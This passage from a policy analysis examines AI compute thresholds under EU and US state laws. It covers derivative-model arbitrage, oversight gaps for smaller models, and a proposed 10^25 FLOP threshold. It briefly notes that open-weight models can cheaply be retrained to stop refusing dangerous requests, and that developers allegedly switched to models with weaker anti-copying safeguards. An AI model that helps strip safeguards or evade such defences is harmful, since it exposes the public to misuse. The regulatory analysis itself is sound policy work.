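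The alleged conduct shows how quickly these companies adapt to an obstacle that matters to them. According to Anthropic's February account, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic within 24 hours when Anthropic released a new model. Zhipu reportedly switched from Fable to an older Claude model and a rival American model because it judged their safeguards weaker. Anonymous sources cited by The Information said DeepSeek and Moonshot switched to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra after Anthropic tightened its defences. International Business Times UK describes that last claim as unverified.

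Moonshot's training compute appears to have grown within a year from a third of the European threshold to around or above it, even though companies that change suppliers so readily would presumably also adjust a training run if a compute threshold constrained them. The published accusations against these companies concern copying, false accounts and restricted chips, not the size of their training runs.

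### Companies that build on someone else's model

Makers of programming tools have good reasons to build derivative models, because their customers constantly show them which suggestions work. In June 2026, Zvi listed a new model from Cursor, one of the best-known of these tools. Such a company's duties under European rules depend on which model it starts from and how much training it adds.

Under the European Commission's threshold, a company becomes the provider of a modified model if the modification uses a third of the original model's compute. For a coding company starting from Kimi K2, that is 10^24 FLOP, which costs about $0.7 million at Heim and Koessler's prices. If the company did as much reinforcement learning as Xiaomi seems to have bought for $2.62 million, it would use almost four times that much compute. The Commission expected few modifiers to reach the threshold, but that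 expectation looks less safe now that developers spend heavily on reinforcement learning and strong open-weight models take so little compute to pre-train.

The company still has little reason to keep its modification below a third of the original model's training compute. If it reached a third, the finished model would have used about 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP in total, which is below the European threshold for systemic risk, so the company would take on only an ordinary provider's duties, such as documentation.

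The incentive is stronger with K3, because passing the mark could also bring the systemic-risk duties. Suppose the company adds the same 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP to K3.

| What the builder assumes about K3 | One-third mark | Is the builder a provider with systemic-risk duties? |
|---|---|---|
| It took 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP | 8 × 10^24 | No |
| It took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 4 × 10^24 | No, but only just |
| The builder can't estimate the total | 3.3 × 10^24 | Yes |

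A builder that wants to avoid the duties therefore has an incentive to choose a high estimate of the original model's compute. It would give up no capability and pay for no extra compute, so this form of arbitrage has fewer drawbacks than cutting a training run. A regulator would struggle to prove the estimate wrong unless the original developer disclosed the total.

People who weaken a model's safeguards don't need to work around the thresholds, because such changes can take a very small share of the original compute. At 1%, modifying K2 would take 3 × 10^22 FLOP, a thirty-third of the European threshold, and cost about $21,000. K2 and any lightly modified version of it are also far below the American states' threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Someone who publishes a version of an open-weight model that no longer refuses dangerous requests therefore avoids no duty under these laws, because they impose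 none at that scale.

### Four explanations for the small training runs

#### Limited chips

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips. At 41% of full speed, the rate assumed earlier for GPT-6 Astra, those chips would take about 140 days to reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP and 3.8 years to reach the American threshold of 10^26. DeepSeek could therefore have crossed the European threshold on those chips, but crossing the American one would have been impractical.

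Moonshot's growth also fits this explanation. Kratsios alleged that the company had acquired servers with Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips and used similar hardware in Thailand. If so, it trained a much larger model once it had better chips. According to The Insider, demand for K3 was then so high that Moonshot ran short of computing power and stopped registering new users. That shortage would give it a reason to use less computing power for training.

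#### Cost

Money was probably a stronger limit in 2024 than in 2026. Zvi reported in June 2026 that DeepSeek was raising $7.5 billion. A 10^26 run would cost about 1% of that at Heim and Koessler's prices, so if DeepSeek's later models are small, lack of money can't be the only reason. A company with money can still prefer to train cheaply, especially when it competes on price. ClawBeat reports that MiMo-V2.6-Pro costs customers a fraction of what its competitors charge, and attributes the model's improvement to a greatly expanded reinforcement learning stage, which raises compute.

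#### Distance from regulators

The state laws also apply to foreign developers, and Chinese models have American users. The Straits Times reports that many companies prefer them to more powerful but more expensive American models, and Zvi noted that Microsoft was considering DeepSeek for its Copilot assistant. But a state attorney general would struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no American office or assets. Washington poses a more serious threat to Chinese developers. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that companies that stole American technology could face sanctions and trade blacklisting.

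A developer that does not expect a law to be enforced against it can ignore the law's duties, so it has no need to keep its models below the threshold. Distance from regulators could therefore explain why a company fails to comply, but it makes deliberate arbitrage less likely.

#### A wish to avoid duties

If mid-tier developers were avoiding the law, their largest training runs should stay just below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP even as the companies acquired more chips. V3 and K2 were too small to fit that pattern, and K3 was probably too large. MiMo-V2.6-Pro might fit, but its estimated total depends heavily on how many tokens Xiaomi used, and expanding reinforcement learning would have been an odd choice if Xiaomi wanted to keep the total down.

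Chinese developers are a poor test of this explanation because chip controls and weak enforcement both affect them. Mistral would be a better test. It is based in France, where the AI Act applies, can buy chips that Chinese firms can't, and is much smaller than the American leaders. A Mistral model trained with 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP would be far more suspicious than a DeepSeek model with the same total, particularly if Mistral had planned a larger run before August 2025.

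## How much oversight is lost below the threshold, and whom a lower one would affect

If the compute estimates for Kimi K3 and MiMo-V2.6-Pro are right, Moonshot and Xiaomi don't have to report to California on those models. By McCandlish's account, Anthropic doesn't have to report on most of the Claude models it released in 2026 either. But the amount of oversight the public loses differs between these cases, because the state laws attach some duties to a model and others to the company that made it.

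### What a developer owes for a smaller model

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in yearly revenue trains one model on 2 × 10^26 FLOP and another on 6 × 10^25 FLOP. A rival with the same revenue has never trained a model on more than 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The table shows the legal obligations each would have in 2028, when the last parts of the Illinois law take effect.

| Duty | The 2 × 10^26 model | The same developer's smaller model | The rival's model |
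|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Must cover it | The developer needs a framework but can leave this model out | None |
| Transparency report with risk assessments | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Reports of critical incidents | Required | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Regular summaries of risk from internal use | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Yearly audit (Illinois) | Covers it | The audit takes place, but few of the duties it checks concern this model | None |
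| Disclosure statement (New York) | Required | The developer files one because of the larger model | None |
| Protection for safety staff who report a danger (California) | Yes | Yes | Only under general whistleblower law |

The framework has a narrow scope. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, it "applies to the large frontier developer's frontier models", and the texts from the New York State Legislature and the Illinois General Assembly use the same phrase. California and Illinois encourage developers to report critical incidents involving smaller models but don't require it, and New York's reporting rules don't mention such incidents.

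The ban on misleading statements is similarly limited, because it concerns catastrophic risk, which all three laws define in terms of frontier models. A company that published a falsely reassuring safety assessment of a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations would not risk a penalty under SB 53. It could still face a lawsuit under general law, as OpenAI does.

California's protection for employees under SB 53 goes further, covering danger from any "foundation model" (a broadly trained, general-purpose model) that a frontier developer makes, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. An employee responsible for safety at the first company could therefore report the smaller model's dangers to the Attorney General, and it would be illegal for the company to retaliate, although the company would not have to report the dangers itself. Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous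 internal channel for such complaints, send the person who complained a monthly update, and share the complaints with directors every quarter.

New York's disclosure requirement also applies only to large frontier developers, which may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a disclosure statement. If the company is privately held, the statement must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it. New York divides the cost of running the scheme among the large frontier developers, so each company that stays outside that group increases the others' share.

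A company can't easily stop being a frontier developer. California and New York define one as a person who "has trained" a model above the threshold, so one large run is enough even if every later model is small. Illinois's definition uses "trains", which could let a company out once it stops. If the reported figures for GPT-6 Astra are right, OpenAI will need a framework in California whatever it trains next. It could avoid the reports on each later model by keeping those models below 10^26, but it would still have the company-wide duties.

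Developers must also publish a transparency report for a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, and each large developer describes in its own framework how it decides which modifications are substantial. A company could classify a small model distilled from its flagship as new rather than modified, and then publish nothing about it.

Developers that sell in Europe escape much less oversight. A model trained on 6 × 10^25 FLOP is well above the European threshold, so its provider still has all the systemic-risk duties there. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules by the think tank CSIS, concludes that the European regime covers more models and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, than any American state law. All nine, including the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, call for companies to publish a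 safety framework, although they may redact or summarise it.

If a company sells in both places and has signed that chapter, the main loss is that American officials don't receive the reports. A company that offers its 6 × 10^25 model only in the United States would have no safety reporting duties for that model under these laws.

### How far uncovered models are behind

The missing duties matter more if uncovered models are nearly as capable as the covered ones. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trailed the leaders by about four months. In July, the UK AI Security Institute put two Chinese models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. All the compute estimates for open-weight models in the earlier tables are below 10^26 FLOP, so these lags are a fair guide to what developers can build without triggering the state laws.

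If the lag reported by the institute continued, an open-weight model that could hack as well as GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026, would appear between January and April 2027. Its developer would have no obligations under California's law unless it trained the model with more than four times the highest estimate of K3's pre-training compute.

A four-month lag gives governments some warning, but how much depends on how they learn of the danger. If a covered model shows a new ability in an incident that its developer must report, California hears within 15 days, about three and a half months before open-weight models catch up. If the only sign is in the summary of risks from internal use that large developers send every three months, the state may have one month. The public gets an anonymised report once a year, and by then an open-weight model with the same ability could have been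 available for eight months.

Those lags don't describe the uncovered models as a group. Some Claude models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP were at the frontier, so the best uncovered models may have no lag. But most open-weight models are further behind than the best open-weight models. A lag in months also doesn't measure the gap in ability, which is larger when the leading models are improving quickly.

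Test results also don't measure safeguards. OpenAI can refuse a customer's request to attack a network, whereas anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it to stop refusing. Two models with the same score can therefore pose different risks, and a weaker open-weight model may be more dangerous in practice than a stronger model with safeguards. The institute's result covers two models on one kind of task, so it is weak evidence of how far behind such models are in biology.

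The lag may also depend on what the leading developers do. If Chinese developers gained much of their ability by training on Claude's answers, better defences against copying would lengthen the lag for reasons unrelated to compute thresholds.

### The proposal to lower the threshold to 10^25

Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25 FLOP for large developers. The American threshold would then match the European one. It would also cover K3 if the higher estimates of its compute are right and Moonshot counts as a large developer.

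By October a federal draft with the lower threshold was circulating in Congress. David Sacks, a venture capitalist whom Trump chose as his AI adviser in late 2024, attacked it on X. As quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he called it "Anthropic-written" and said some of its ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but predicted that as drafted it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

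24/7 Wall St. summarises the bill as broad enough to reach startups far below 10^25, but a threshold at 10^25 by itself covers only companies that train a model above it or, on a broad reading, modify one.

The bill's burden on startups depends mostly on whether it has a revenue condition, and 24/7 Wall St. doesn't mention one. Anthropic's public proposal was limited to large developers, and its earlier model framework for legislators, according to CSIS, was meant to apply only to the largest AI systems and developers. All three state laws use the $500 million revenue test. If the federal draft kept that test and the states' lighter duties for smaller firms, a startup that crossed 10^25 would face few new costs. Sacks has a much stronger case if the draft has no revenue test.

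At least two federal efforts were under way before he wrote, and it isn't clear that he meant either. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes a bipartisan draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, the Great American AI Act. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reports that Senators Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune were preparing a separate bill, which her sources considered the only one with a chance of passing before 2027.

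A federal law could make the state thresholds irrelevant, leaving developers only the federal definition to track. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considers the Great American AI Act the best federal framework proposed so far but thinks it would do more harm than good as written, because it would override state AI laws so broadly.

A federal law could change California's threshold even without overriding state law. Under SB 53, when the Department of Technology recommends updates to the act's definitions, it must follow any definition in federal law that is consistent with the act's purposes. It must also favour definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. Compute meets the first two conditions better than capability tests do, but outsiders can't currently verify most compute totals.

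The first state to lower its threshold would give up some of the uniformity that the governors wanted. In IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Governor Hochul praises "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". If California alone lowered its threshold to 10^25, a company with a 6 × 10^25 model would have to publish a transparency report there but not in New York or Illinois.

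### How many models a lower threshold would cover

Kumar and Manning forecast in April 2025 how many released models would exceed each threshold. They projected that the total compute available for AI would grow about 4.1 times a year. They assigned 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. Then they divided that compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% ranges in brackets.

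| By the end of | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |

On the median forecast, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would roughly triple the number of models above it at the end of 2026, but only double the number at the end of 2028, because more developers would have passed 10^26 by then anyway.

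Kumar and Manning tested their method by "forecasting" 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within the 90% range. But they had built the method from 2017 to 2023 data, so this test was easier to pass than a test on future years would be.

Counts from 2025 fit the forecast reasonably well. The paper put the April 2025 totals at about 30 models above 10^25 and two above 10^26, and Epoch AI's list reached 33 above 10^25 by mid-2025.

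Kumar and Manning's forecast for 10^26 looks too high for 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, written after the state enacted its law in July, refers to a "handful" of such models. If that means about five, the total would have to more than double in under six months to reach even the bottom of the forecast range for the end of 2026. The firm also cites a projection of about 30 by 2027, which is close to the bottom of the range for the end of that year.

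A law firm can't count models whose developers keep their totals secret, so the true number may be higher. But there would also be a shortfall if developers had moved compute from ever-larger pre-training runs into reinforcement learning and experiments. The forecast assumed that they would keep dividing compute among models in the same proportions. If they didn't, some of the models forecast to pass 10^26 are probably between the two thresholds, and a lower threshold would add more models than the forecast implies.

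The forecast also counts models, whereas the laws regulate companies. It includes models offered only in China and may include image and video generators that the laws don't cover. It leaves out modified versions of other developers' models, and it uses a database of notable models that misses some smaller ones.

Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the frontier, covering every new model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. Their median forecast is that this would cover 14 to 16 new models each year from 2025 to 2028, which would give a regulator a steady workload. If Grok 4's training run, at an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, is still the largest, the threshold would now be 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

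Such a threshold would not end arbitrage. The record for the largest run can only go up, so a developer that stayed below today's threshold would also be below every later one. The threshold would also be hard to apply, because a company can't tell how close it is to a rival's secret total.

### Who would have a reason to stay below 10^25

A lower threshold would be much harder for a leading developer to avoid. Under the scaling law Pistillo and Villalobos used, cutting a run from 1.2 × 10^26 to 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP raises a model's error by about 3.6%, while cutting it to 9.5 × 10^24 raises the error by about 46%. No company racing for the lead would accept a 46% increase to escape a reporting duty, and few would accept it to escape a 60-day delay.

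The models closest to 10^26 in Epoch AI's estimates came from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Near 10^25 the developers are more varied, and include Inflection AI and Zhipu as well as Meta, Nvidia and Alibaba. Compliance is a larger share of costs for the smaller developers. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the highest estimate of first-year compliance costs, $843,000, is about 1% of the cost of a 10^26 run but 12% of the cost of a 10^25 run.

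The table applies the inequality C + D > V to companies of different sizes, using the $843,000 estimate and assuming no delay to the release.

| Yearly revenue | Avoidance pays if the smaller model loses less than | Duties above 10^25 with a $500 million revenue test | Duties above 10^25 without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 4.2% of sales | Light | Full |
| $200 million | 0.42% of sales | Light | Full |
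| $600 million | 0.14% of sales | Full | Full |
| $65 billion | 0.0013% of sales | Full | Full |

Without a revenue test, the $20 million company has a real motive to shrink its model, since it could lose up to 4% of its sales and still come out ahead. With the test, it would avoid almost nothing by doing so. The companies that would then owe the full duties have so much revenue that even a slightly worse model would probably cost them more than compliance. Sacks's worry therefore applies more to the European rules, which have no revenue threshold, than to Anthropic's public proposal.

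A 10^25 threshold with a revenue test would add established companies rather than startups. On Epoch AI's estimates, they would include Meta, for Llama 3.1 405B at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, ByteDance, for Doubao-pro at 2.5 × 10^25, and Nvidia, for Nemotron-4 340B, unless the laws already cover them for a larger model. Xiaomi would have the clearest new reason for arbitrage, if it expected California to enforce the law. Estimates for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro fall on both sides of 10^25, so a small cut in training compute could keep its next model below the threshold in California as well as Europe.

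Kumar and Manning's forecast also puts a rough limit on the claim about Silicon Valley. At the top of their range, a 10^25 threshold would cover 306 models at the end of 2028. Even if each came from a different company, that would be 306 companies worldwide, while Silicon Valley alone has thousands of startups.

Modified models could greatly increase the number of developers a lower threshold would cover. SB 53 is ambiguous about who counts the original developer's compute. This rarely matters at 10^26 FLOP, because the open-weight models with known totals are all smaller, but it would matter a great deal at 10^25. If a startup added 1% more training to Llama 3.1 405B, the resulting model's total would be 3.84 × 10^25 FLOP. On a broad reading of the law, the startup would become a frontier developer after spending about $270,000 on compute.

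A federal bill with a lower threshold could rule out that reading by counting only the compute a company itself uses. That would protect startups but also exempt the makers of derivative models, including those who remove a model's safeguards.

A lower threshold would also become outdated as algorithms improve. Legislators could lower it tenfold again, but a 10^24 run costs about $0.7 million, less than the highest estimate of annual compliance costs. Well over a hundred developers might then be above the compute threshold, and the revenue test would mostly determine which of them owe the full duties.
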